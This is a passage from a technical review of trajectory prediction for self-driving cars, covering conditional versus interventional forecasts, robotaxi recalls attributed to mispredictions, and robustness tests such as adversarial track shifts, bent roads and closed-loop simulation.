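The planner's turns would have a predicted conflict rate of 18% and an actual rate of 80%. The gap shrinks if the predictor's input includes the cues that human drivers respond to. The data usually include an oncoming car's deceleration but not a wave or a flash of the headlights.

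*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrates the same error in a simulation where drivers can react. Two cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. According to the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan in the simulation, the human sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they braked much later than forecast.

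The mathematics shows where the false confidence comes from. Let h and r be the states of the human-driven car and the robot car. In the simulation, each car's next state depends on both cars' present states. The two forecasts are

$$p(h_{1:T}\mid do(r_{1:T}))=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(h_t\mid h_{t-1},r_{t-1})$$

$$p(h_{1:T}\mid r_{1:T})\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(h_t\mid h_{t-1},r_{t-1})\,p(r_t\mid h_{t-1},r_{t-1})$$

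The extra factor in the conditional forecast is the probability that a human driver in the robot's place would have driven the planned path. A human driver would have accelerated only if the other car was already falling back. The factor therefore gives more weight to futures where the other car yields early, even though the robot will accelerate whether or not the other car yields.

In an interventional forecast, the human's motion over the next two seconds also cannot depend on what the self-driving car plans to do after that. Tang and colleagues used this to test Trajectron++ on nuScenes. They divided the car's six-second path into three equal parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The last two parts should have contributed nothing, but they supplied 39% of the improvement in average displacement error. The total improvement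 averaged only 2.4 centimetres, though it varied widely between scenes.

The cause was a component that summarises the whole planned path in one vector that influences every step of the forecast. When the researchers blocked this connection, the average contribution of the last two parts fell to zero. The results below show why this fix would not improve the score on an ordinary benchmark.

| Version of Trajectron++ | minADE (m) | NLL |
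|---|---|---|
| Without the planned path | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| With the planned path | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| With the planned path, connection blocked | 1.61 | 1.77 |

The flawed version has the best NLL because the test recordings come from human drivers who responded to one another, so a car's later path contains information about what its neighbours did earlier. Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks admit only models whose forecasts do not depend on later parts of the plan, and compare accuracy among those.

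Passing that test would not correct the left-turn forecast. The oncoming driver decides whether to yield before the turn begins, so even the first half-second of the turn is misleading evidence of yielding. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest also checking the probability the model assigns to the planned path before using that path as a query. This would catch a bizarre plan, but it would let the left turn through, because 22% of human drivers in the example make that turn.

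### When other drivers react

The 20% figure is based on the assumption that an oncoming driver who does not intend to yield will not brake for a car that turns anyway. Most drivers will try to brake. Let r be the share of drivers not intending to yield who notice the turn and give way in time. The share of all oncoming drivers who give way to a forced turn is then 0.2 + 0.8r. Some of the 40 drivers in the recordings who did not intend to yield will also have braked, so the recorded share who gave way becomes (180 + 40r)/220.

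| Share who brake in time, r | Give way in recorded turns | Give way in forced turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Reactions narrow the gap, but the conditional forecast stays too optimistic unless everyone brakes in time. The value of r also depends heavily on the situation. It may be close to 1 when the oncoming car is 80 metres away and close to 0 when the car is 15 metres away at the same speed.

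Ignoring reactions also causes problems, because a car that assumes r = 0 may wait a very long time to turn or merge in dense traffic. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) estimates how responsive a driver is by comparing the behaviour predicted without the self-driving car with what happens when the car is present, and attributes the whole difference to the car. The paper describes this as an approximation, since the driver may be braking for a vehicle three cars ahead. In that case, the planner would overestimate its influence.

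*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) instead uses a learned driver model to move every car in a simulated scene step by step. A planner can fix its own path and let the other cars respond as the scene unfolds, which prevents them from reacting to events that have not happened yet. Tang and colleagues recommend a similar use of joint predictors. A simulated driver can still learn the wrong reaction if the training recordings leave out what real drivers saw.

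In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), a planner performed better with a conditional predictor than with one that ignored its plan, and about as well as with an oracle. This is some evidence that modelling reactions helps in practice, but it is weaker evidence for forced turns, because an average over many scenes can be good even if the forecasts for a few aggressive plans are badly wrong.

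Recordings also contain few cases from which to learn r. In the example, human drivers turned in front of someone who did not intend to yield in only 40 of 1,000 encounters. They probably did so when the gap was longest or the oncoming car was slowest, which made braking easy. A model that generalizes from these cases to shorter gaps will overestimate how many oncoming drivers can stop.

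## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Between 2022 and 2025, robotaxi companies in the United States filed at least four recalls in which they attributed crashes to wrong predictions. One of these crashes happened during an unprotected left turn. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The remedy for robotaxis is usually a software update, and in all four cases the companies had updated their cars before filing. The filings are short, and each gives only the company's account of the crash.

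### The oncoming car in the right-turn lane

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another car was approaching in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph (64 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car then left the right-turn lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

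Stopping made sense if the other car was going to turn right, since both cars would have been entering the same street. But if the other car was going straight, the Cruise car needed to get out of its way. The damage to the Cruise car's rear suggests that it was already most of the way across, so it might have avoided the crash by continuing.

The other car's speed was evidence against a right turn. At 40 mph, a 12-metre-radius turn requires 2.7 g of sideways acceleration, but ordinary tyres provide only about 0.8 g on a dry road. The car would first have had to slow to about 22 mph, which takes about 14 metres of very hard braking. It may still have had room to brake, but most drivers who intend to turn right would have slowed down earlier.

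In a hypothetical example of how much speed could matter, 980 of 1,000 cars in such a lane turn right and 20 illegally go straight. Close to the intersection, 10 cars from each group are still going 40 mph. A right turn is 98% likely based on the lane alone, but only 50% likely for a car still going that fast near the intersection.

Cruise defended the forecast, arguing that the other car's lane reasonably indicated a right turn. The police report found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in the right-turn lane. Self-driving cars also have to anticipate drivers who break the rules, so the other driver's fault does not show that the forecast was good.

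After the crash, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its cars operated. On July 6 it released new software with better predictions for similar conditions, and gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise says the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The recall covered 80 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed the recall at NHTSA's suggestion.

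### The bus with a hidden front section

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, which at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus* (Wessling, 2023) reports that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

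The software used the front section of the bus to predict the rear section, much as a predictor may use a neighbouring car to predict the target. This cue was relevant because the two sections of a bus move together. But the software mistakenly gave more weight to an outdated estimate of the hidden front section than to the visible slowing of the rear section. A tracking system can reduce this risk by increasing the uncertainty of its estimate the longer an object stays hidden.

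Cruise's cars had been driving with the fault since January 12, ten weeks before the crash. It took effect only after an unusual sequence of events: both sections of the bus had to be visible first, then the rear had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. Wessling reports that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said similar incidents were extremely unlikely in simulations, even under very similar conditions. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault. Cruise updated all its cars two days after the crash and recalled 300 vehicles.

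### The pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind. The tow truck did not stop after the first collision. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

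A vehicle normally moves in roughly the direction it points, so its heading helps predict its path. This pickup was being towed backwards and pointed in a different direction from the one it was moving in. Its rearmost wheels, presumably the front ones, were turned to one side, which kept it from lining up behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to this "persistent orientation mismatch".

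Neither document describes the predicted path. If the software relied mainly on the pickup's heading, it may have predicted that the pickup would leave the lane. Assuming the pickup would keep its recent velocity would probably have given a better forecast, since the pickup was moving steadily along the road. This would be an unusual case of a very simple method outperforming a sophisticated predictor.

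Waymo began updating its fleet on December 20 and finished on January 12. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### The car that stopped at the end of a driveway

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes what can happen when the robotaxi is travelling at more than 40 mph and another car edges out of a driveway towards its lane, then stops. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, plan its path based on that prediction, and be unable to avoid the car in time.

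The word "confident" suggests that the error was in the predicted probabilities. A car edging out of a driveway may pull out or wait, and a forecast can include both possibilities but give almost all the probability to the wrong one. minADE would not reveal this error, as in the earlier example of a right turn with a probability of 5%. Slowing down makes sense if the chance of the car pulling out is 60%, but at 98% a planner may commit to steering behind the car. Zoox does not describe the planned path, so this manoeuvre is only one possibility.

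Zoox reports that the condition occurs only above 40 mph. The filing leaves unclear whether the prediction gets worse at higher speeds or the same mistake becomes harder to correct. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph and 20 metres from 30 mph. If this difference explains the threshold, the software may also have made the wrong prediction at lower speeds, where the car could still stop in time.

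Zoox suspended all driverless operations after the crash and resumed some on April 10, on routes below 40 mph. It identified the root cause the next day, tested a fix in simulation and in cars with human drivers, and had updated every vehicle on public roads by April 17. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

### Later recalls with other causes

Several of Waymo's later recalls concern mistakes in perception or decision-making. In December 2025, the company recalled software that could let a car drive on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a robotaxi that was yielding to the bus might determine that it was in the way and proceed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers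 cars that drove into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

In November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls on the same day, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision. The problem, described as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), was not a failure to predict another road user's motion.

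The other November recall, about intersections where police direct traffic by hand, is harder to classify. The most detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies. On May 8, 2026, a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the intersection appeared clear. The robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

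Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of what is probably the same Austin crash, although the public version omits the exact day. According to Waymo's report, the robotaxi stopped, entered the intersection after cross traffic had cleared, and slowed for a car that an officer had directed to cross. The two vehicles then collided. The report does not mention a blocked view of the officer.

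If the AutoSpies account is right, the robotaxi probably stopped following an instruction once it could no longer detect the person who gave it. This is roughly the opposite of the Cruise bus crash, where the software relied on old information for too long. A wrong forecast of the crossing car may also have contributed, but neither account includes the software's predictions.

Waymo's later recalls are also a reason to be cautious when manufacturers say they have fixed a defect. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix. Wilkins reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes, but three of its cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes a few days later. The prediction faults may have been easier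 to fix, but the four filings on them include no test results that outsiders could check.

### What would settle the cause

None of the four prediction filings shows that a learned component relied on an irrelevant road user. The filings do not identify the predictor's inputs or state whether it was a neural network. Cruise and Waymo entered "NR" ("not reported") in the field for the cause of the defect, and Zoox largely repeated its description of the problem there.

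The Cruise left turn looks more like overreliance on a lane rule. Unlike the parked cars in the earlier example, a lane marking does influence drivers, but the prediction fails when a driver ignores it. In the other three cases, the suspected cues come from the mispredicted vehicle itself. Still, an irrelevant car elsewhere in the scene could have worsened any of these forecasts without the company noticing, unless it tested for that.

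An investigation would start with the logs from the crash. They would need to contain the position, speed and heading that the perception system reported for every road user, the map, and each forecast with its probabilities. If the perception system had put the pickup in the wrong place, for example, the predictor might not have been the source of the error.

Engineers could then run the same version of the software on the logged input and check that it reproduces the forecast. After that, they could change one feature at a time:

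| Crash | Change to the replay | Result that would support the suspected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Mark the right-turn lane as a lane for straight travel | The probability of a right turn drops sharply |
| Cruise, bus | Remove the hidden front section | The software predicts that the rear section will slow down |
| Waymo, pickup | Turn the pickup's heading to match its direction of travel | The software predicts that the pickup will stay in the lane |
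| Zoox, driveway | Lower the robotaxi's speed to 35 mph | The forecast becomes less confident, so speed affects the prediction itself |

To look for spurious cues, the engineers would also delete surrounding agents in different combinations. If deleting a parked car cut the predicted chance of a right turn from 95% to 40%, while changing the lane marking barely affected it, reliance on an irrelevant road user would better explain the Cruise crash. The engineers would need to repeat the test on similar scenes, since a change in one scene could be a coincidence.

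Cruise could check whether its original probability was reasonable by finding other cars that approached in right-turn lanes at about 40 mph and counting how many turned. Replaying one crash cannot show this.

Testing whether a better forecast would have prevented the crash requires a closed-loop simulation, because the other driver might have reacted differently if the Cruise car had kept moving. Cruise's claim that its updated software would have avoided the collision depends on how the company modelled that driver, which the filing does not explain.

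The companies probably have much of this material, and regulators can ask for it. In a 2026 information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for the causal and contributing factors of an incident and the significant underlying facts and evidence. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. These investigations could produce a more detailed public account than a recall filing does.

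### Why recall counts give no failure rate

The number of vehicles in a recall is the number that were running the affected software. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after a single crash with a bus. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 were ten times as large as its recall over the towed pickup, mainly because the company had many more cars.

Counting recalls is not much better, since a wrong prediction rarely leads to a recall unless it causes a crash. Whether a crash leads to a recall also depends on the company and the regulator. Waymo filed the towed-pickup recall after several discussions with NHTSA, even though it considered the situation exceptionally rare and both collisions minor.

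Cruise's left-turn filing comes closest to giving a rate, with one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Because this rate is based on a single crash, its 95% confidence interval under a standard Poisson model is wide, from about one crash in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000.

The total may also include turns made with older software. Cruise released the recalled version on May 13, three weeks before the crash. If its 80 cars had made all the turns in those three weeks, each would have averaged about 74 unprotected left turns a day.

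More importantly, most of those turns probably did not involve a speeding car in a right-turn lane. The crash rate depends on how often cars meet a situation and how often they fail in it:

$$P(\text{crash})=P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{situation})$$

The filing does not include the number of Cruise's turns that involved such a car. If only ten did, the software crashed in one of ten difficult cases, even though its crash rate over all turns was tiny.

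Two Waymo cars running software with the same fault hit the same towed pickup. The shared fault made the second collision much more likely than Waymo's rate of such collisions per mile would suggest. That rate was very low, because Waymo had driven over 10 million fully autonomous miles by February 2024.

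## Tests with altered tracks, new roads and closed-loop driving

Researchers can look for dangerous situations before a car fails in one, whereas recall filings describe them only afterward. Besides deleting agents, researchers shift a car's past positions slightly, bend a straight road into a turn, run the predictor on recordings from an unfamiliar city, or use its forecasts to steer a simulated car. Few of these tests were designed to measure reliance on irrelevant road users, but some of the results provide evidence about it.

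### Small changes to past motion

A track test shifts one agent's recorded positions and runs the predictor again. Most studies look for the worst case, which is the set of shifts δ that produces the largest error while each shift stays within a limit ε. With x for the recorded scene, f for the predictor and y for the true path, the result is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{error}\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } t$$

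Further limits on speed and acceleration exclude tracks that no real car could drive.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested three predictors on three datasets with altered tracks. It allowed shifts of up to 1 metre, about as far as a car in the middle of its lane can move without leaving it. The average displacement error rose by 167% and the endpoint error by 150%. On one urban dataset, shifts of at most 20 centimetres raised the average displacement error by 86%.

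In one test scene, a car drives straight ahead alongside the self-driving car. Shifting the car's track by up to half a metre increased the average leftward deviation of its predicted path from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so it appeared to be changing lanes. The planner would have responded by braking at 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

Worst-case results do not measure how often such errors occur. When Jost and colleagues added random noise to the tracks for QEANet and LAformer, the error in a typical scene changed by only about 1 to 2%, so ordinary measurement noise seems fairly harmless to these models. The harmful tracks have frequent changes of acceleration, a pattern that also occurs in real traffic. Zhang and colleagues built a simple detector that caught 88% of the altered tracks but wrongly flagged 27% of the normal ones.

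In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) criticise the earlier study for taking its physical limits from the recordings. The nuScenes data contain accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can reach. When they reran the earlier method on nuScenes, 9 to 14% of the altered tracks were physically impossible. With corrected limits, the method raised the average error by at most about 3%. Their own search method, under the corrected limits, raised it by 70 to 85% for four versions of the predictors AgentFormer and Trajectron++. The weakness therefore remains when the altered tracks are physically possible, but its measured size depends heavily on the search method.

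Much of the increase comes from the most recent part of the track. When Cao and colleagues kept the altered car's present position and motion as recorded, the error rose by only 15 to 32%. Some of the remaining difference is not a fault, because the test compares forecasts from the altered track with the original recording. If an altered track ends at 10.5 metres per second instead of 10, a sensible forecast puts the car 3 metres further along after six seconds, and the test counts those 3 metres as an error.

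### Effects on other agents' forecasts

Altering a car's past track gives little information about how much the predictor relies on the cars around it, so Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with half or all of the surrounding agents deleted. The errors on altered tracks stayed about the same, so the models were mostly reacting to the target's own track.

A more direct test alters one car's track and measures the forecast error for the other cars. Cao and colleagues found an average error of 2.03 metres for AgentFormer and 1.98 metres for Trajectron++. If the ordinary errors of 1.83 and 1.88 metres are a fair baseline, these are increases of 11% and 5%, far smaller than the overall effect. Individual scenes can be much worse; in one, altering one car's track changed another car's predicted right turn into a left turn. The experiment did not use human labels of causal agents, which would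 show whether such changes come from relevant or irrelevant neighbours.

The clearest results on neighbours concern pedestrians. *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) tested six pedestrian predictors and counted a failure whenever two people's predicted paths came within 20 centimetres of each other. This happened in 7 to 16% of unaltered cases. Worst-case shifts to one person's track, averaging 3 to 11 centimetres, raised the failure rate to between 59 and 90%. For one model, random noise nearly five times as large as these shifts caused failures in only 18% of cases.

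Despite these predicted collisions, the models had evidently learned to avoid neighbours to some extent, but not reliably. When Saadatnejad and colleagues ran a search that assumed the neighbours' forecasts would stay fixed, it failed to produce a collision in one example because the model moved the neighbours' predicted paths out of the way. In another, altering one person's track made the predicted paths of two other people collide. A much older model with a hand-written avoidance rule had collisions in at most 1.3% of the altered cases, although such models are less accurate in general.

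Training can reduce the effect of altered tracks. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* a 46% improvement on altered tracks and a 3% loss on normal ones. A model could improve this much by relying less on the target's last few positions, without getting better at ignoring irrelevant traffic.

### Roads bent into turns

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the road instead of the target's path. They used scenes from Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami. With the target driving along the x axis, every point on the map moves sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it lies:

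$$(s_x,\,s_y)\;\rightarrow\;\bigl(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-5)\bigr)$$

The function f is zero for negative values, so the bend starts 5 metres ahead of the car. The function can produce a single turn, two turns in opposite directions, or a series of waves. For each scene, the method tries a set of shapes and keeps the one that puts the largest part of the predicted path off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

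| Predictor | Original road | Single turn | Worst of all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method picks the worst shape for each scene, so these percentages are not failure rates on curved roads in general. They also depend heavily on how sharp the bend is. For LaneGCN, the figure rose from 8% with the gentlest bends to 66% with the sharpest.

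Bahari and colleagues made several checks on whether the altered scenes are realistic. They slowed each car to a speed at which its tyres could hold the tightest part of the bend,

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius. For a radius of 20 metres, this gives 42 km/h. The lane follower stayed on the road in these scenes, which confirms that a car could drive them.

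However, the formula permits cornering at the limit of grip, while most drivers corner far more gently and slow down well before a bend. A real car's track would therefore show it slowing as it approached, a cue that the altered track lacks. The bend also makes the road narrower, because the formula moves points only sideways. One of the paper's example turns reaches an angle of 31 degrees, where the road is 14% narrower than before, so a predicted path leaves it more easily.

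LaneGCN also predicted off-road paths on some real roads. The researchers found these roads by searching maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resembled the altered scenes, using LaneGCN's own map encoder to judge the resemblance. The examples do not give a failure rate.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that LaneGCN mostly extends the target's past motion, because that is enough to predict the future in most training scenes. Fine-tuning on bent roads cut LaneGCN's worst-case figure from 66% to 46% without changing its accuracy on the original scenes. The model could evidently make better use of the map, but ordinary training did little to encourage this.

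The test bends other cars' tracks along with the road, so it cannot detect whether a model infers the lane from traffic instead of the map. Researchers could run the bent scenes again with the surrounding agents deleted. If off-road predictions became more common, the model had been using the traffic to find the road. Researchers could also bend the map while leaving the other cars on their original paths, though cars would then drive across the pavement.

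### New cities and riskier scenes

Testing a predictor on another dataset avoids artificial scenes. *UniTraj* tests each model on all three of its datasets, with two seconds of history and six seconds to predict. The table shows MTR's results, using the same score as the earlier table of errors by manoeuvre (mostly endpoint error in metres).

| Training data | Number of paths | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
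|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The version trained on nuScenes had three and a half times as much error on Waymo scenes as the version trained on Waymo data. The Waymo version had only 8% more error on nuScenes than the nuScenes version, probably in part because the Waymo training set is so much larger. When the researchers trained separate versions of a smaller model, AutoBot, on 30,000 paths from each of the three datasets, the Waymo version had 31% more error on nuScenes than the nuScenes version. But it still had the lowest average error of the three versions across all datasets, so the variety of Waymo's scenes seems to help as well as their number.

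Some of the loss between datasets may come from differences in sensors and annotation. *UniTraj* therefore repeats the test with cities from a single dataset, nuPlan, using AutoBot and 10,000 samples per city:

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

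The paper attributes the Singapore model's poor results to driving on the left. This can be only part of the explanation, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, even though people drive on the right in both Boston and Pittsburgh.

Adding training data helped little in the hardest scenes. *UniTraj* also grades each scene's difficulty by how far the true endpoint lies from the forecast of a Kalman filter, a standard method that here extrapolates the target's past motion. Training MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone reduced its nuScenes score from 4.52 to 2.97 in scenes of medium difficulty, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 in the hardest. Past motion is least informative in those scenes, so the model depends most on the map and other road users.

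*SafeShift* (2023) splits recordings by risk instead of place. It scores each scene for risk, then trains models on the safer scenes and tests them on the riskier ones. The score also reflects what might have happened. A recording in which a driver brakes in time looks harmless, but the driver could have crashed by reacting a second later. This split tests whether a model trained mostly on uneventful traffic can handle the interactions that matter for safety. The 2026 benchmark *ControlledShifts*, described earlier, uses a similar split, but by the number of irrelevant agents.

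A larger error in a new city could come from unfamiliar roads, different driving habits or spurious cues, and these tests do not separate those causes unless they are combined with others, such as deletion. In the earlier example of the shops and the parked cars, deleting the cars would make a model's forecasts worse on that street. Deleting parked cars should improve the same model's forecasts in a city where they have nothing to do with turning, and this reversal would point to a spurious cue.

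### When the forecasts steer the car

All the tests so far are open-loop. In closed-loop testing, the predictor also influences which scenes it meets. If s is a scene and f the predictor, the two kinds of test average the error over different scenes:

$$\text{open loop: }\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\text{human driving}}\bigl[\text{error}(f,s)\bigr]\qquad\text{closed loop: }\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\text{driving with }f}\bigl[\text{error}(f,s)\bigr]$$

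A predictor that often forecasts that cars in the next lane will cut in can make the self-driving car brake repeatedly, and the drivers behind may start to overtake it closely. The predictor then has to forecast manoeuvres that are rare in its training recordings, because the human drivers in those recordings did not provoke them.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator with real-world maps and dense traffic that reacts to the car. They tested each predictor in 50 scenarios with a simple planner called RVO, and in 50 with DESPOT, a more advanced planner that accounts for uncertainty and for other drivers' reactions. The driving score combined safety (how rarely the car came within a metre of another road user), average speed and smoothness.

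Lower error on recorded simulator traffic was not associated with better driving. With the DESPOT planner, predictors with larger errors tended to produce better driving, although Tran and colleagues dismiss this trend as statistically unreliable. The published differences imply a correlation between error and driving score of about zero with the RVO planner and +0.65 with DESPOT, where −1 would be ideal. When the researchers measured the errors while the car was driving, the correlations improved to about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT.

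They conclude that the difference between recorded and interactive traffic accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. These percentages overlap with those for other factors. By the same measure, allowing several predicted paths instead of one accounts for another 70% with RVO, which brings the total to 147%. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 would not be statistically significant. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a car that brakes erratically may make the traffic around it harder to predict.

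A predictor's speed matters as well as its accuracy. The next table gives driving scores with DESPOT, first in real time and then with the simulation slowed to one-thirtieth of that speed to give slow predictors longer to compute.

| Predictor | Uses neighbours | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score when slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | no | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
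| Constant acceleration | no | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | no | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | yes | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | yes | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | yes | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | no | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |
| Social nearest neighbour | yes | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

The two simplest prediction methods led to the best driving in real time because the planner could use them far more often. Constant acceleration ranked first even when the simulation was slowed down.

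Two pairs of predictors in the table differ mainly in whether they use information about surrounding agents. In the slowed simulation, the plain LSTM (a recurrent network) scored higher than Social LSTM, and the plain nearest-neighbour method, which copies the most similar recorded paths, scored higher than its social version. Information about surrounding agents evidently did not improve the driving, perhaps because DESPOT already models how other road users react. But the differences are small and come from only 50 random scenarios per predictor. All eight predictors are much older than the leading models of 2026.

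A simulator's results depend on how realistically its simulated drivers behave. If they brake more readily than real people, a predictor that causes dangerous manoeuvres will appear safe. Some newer simulators use real recordings, such as those in which *LaWanle* found the failed turns described earlier. These simulators reproduce real streets better, but they still need a model of how other drivers react once the car leaves its recorded path.

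Some tests let the car steer but replay the other traffic exactly as recorded. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues connected predictors to two planners and altered the track of a nearby car in 150 scenes. When the car followed its first plan for six seconds, the altered tracks led to 26 collisions with one planner and 10 with the other. Replanning every half second reduced these to 12 and 7, so fresh forecasts corrected many of the mistakes. But in at least one collision, the self-driving car stopped and was hit from behind by a replayed car, which could not brake as a real driver might have.

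### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Closed-loop tests are slow, so researchers have also tried to make scores on recordings reflect how much each forecast error affects the planner's decisions. The ordinary average gives every car's error the same weight. But when a self-driving car is waiting to turn left, a 2-metre error in the forecast for an oncoming car could matter much more than a 4-metre error for a car that is driving away.

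Cao and colleagues used a planning-aware score from Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone. It weights each agent's error by how strongly the planner's cost C, a measure of how bad a plan is, responds to that agent's predicted path. In outline,

$$\text{weighted error}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{ADE}_i,\qquad w_i\propto\left\lVert\frac{\partial C}{\partial\hat y_i}\right\rVert$$

If the oncoming car has a weight of 0.9 and the departing car 0.1, the weighted error in the example is 2.2 metres. Swapping the two errors would raise it to 3.8 metres but leave the ordinary average at 3 metres.

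Altered tracks raised this weighted error by 40 to 53%, compared with 70 to 85% for the ordinary average. Much of the damage therefore affected forecasts that the planner did not depend on, but a large part affected forecasts that it did. The weights can miss dangerous errors if they are calculated from predicted positions. An oncoming car that the model wrongly predicts will turn away then gets almost no weight, because its predicted path is far from the planned one.

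Planning KL-divergence, originally a score for object detection, compares the plan that a planner makes from the system's output with the one it makes from the true scene:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\text{plan}\mid\text{true scene})\,\big\|\,p(\text{plan}\mid\text{system output})\bigr)$$

Some scores count only prediction errors that change the plan. Tran and colleagues point out that these scores still use recorded traffic, so they cannot reflect how other drivers would respond to the new plan.

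Planning-aware scores identify the agents whose forecasts matter to the self-driving car, but not which surrounding agents led the predictor to a wrong forecast. Calculating the weighted error before and after deleting irrelevant agents would show whether spurious cues affect the forecasts that the planner uses.

### Which test detects which fault

| Test | Fault it can detect | What it shows about reliance on other road users |
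|---|---|---|
| Random noise on tracks | Sensitivity to ordinary measurement error | Little, because it does not single out any agent |
| Worst-case change to the target's track | Overreliance on the target's latest motion | Little, unless repeated with the other agents deleted |
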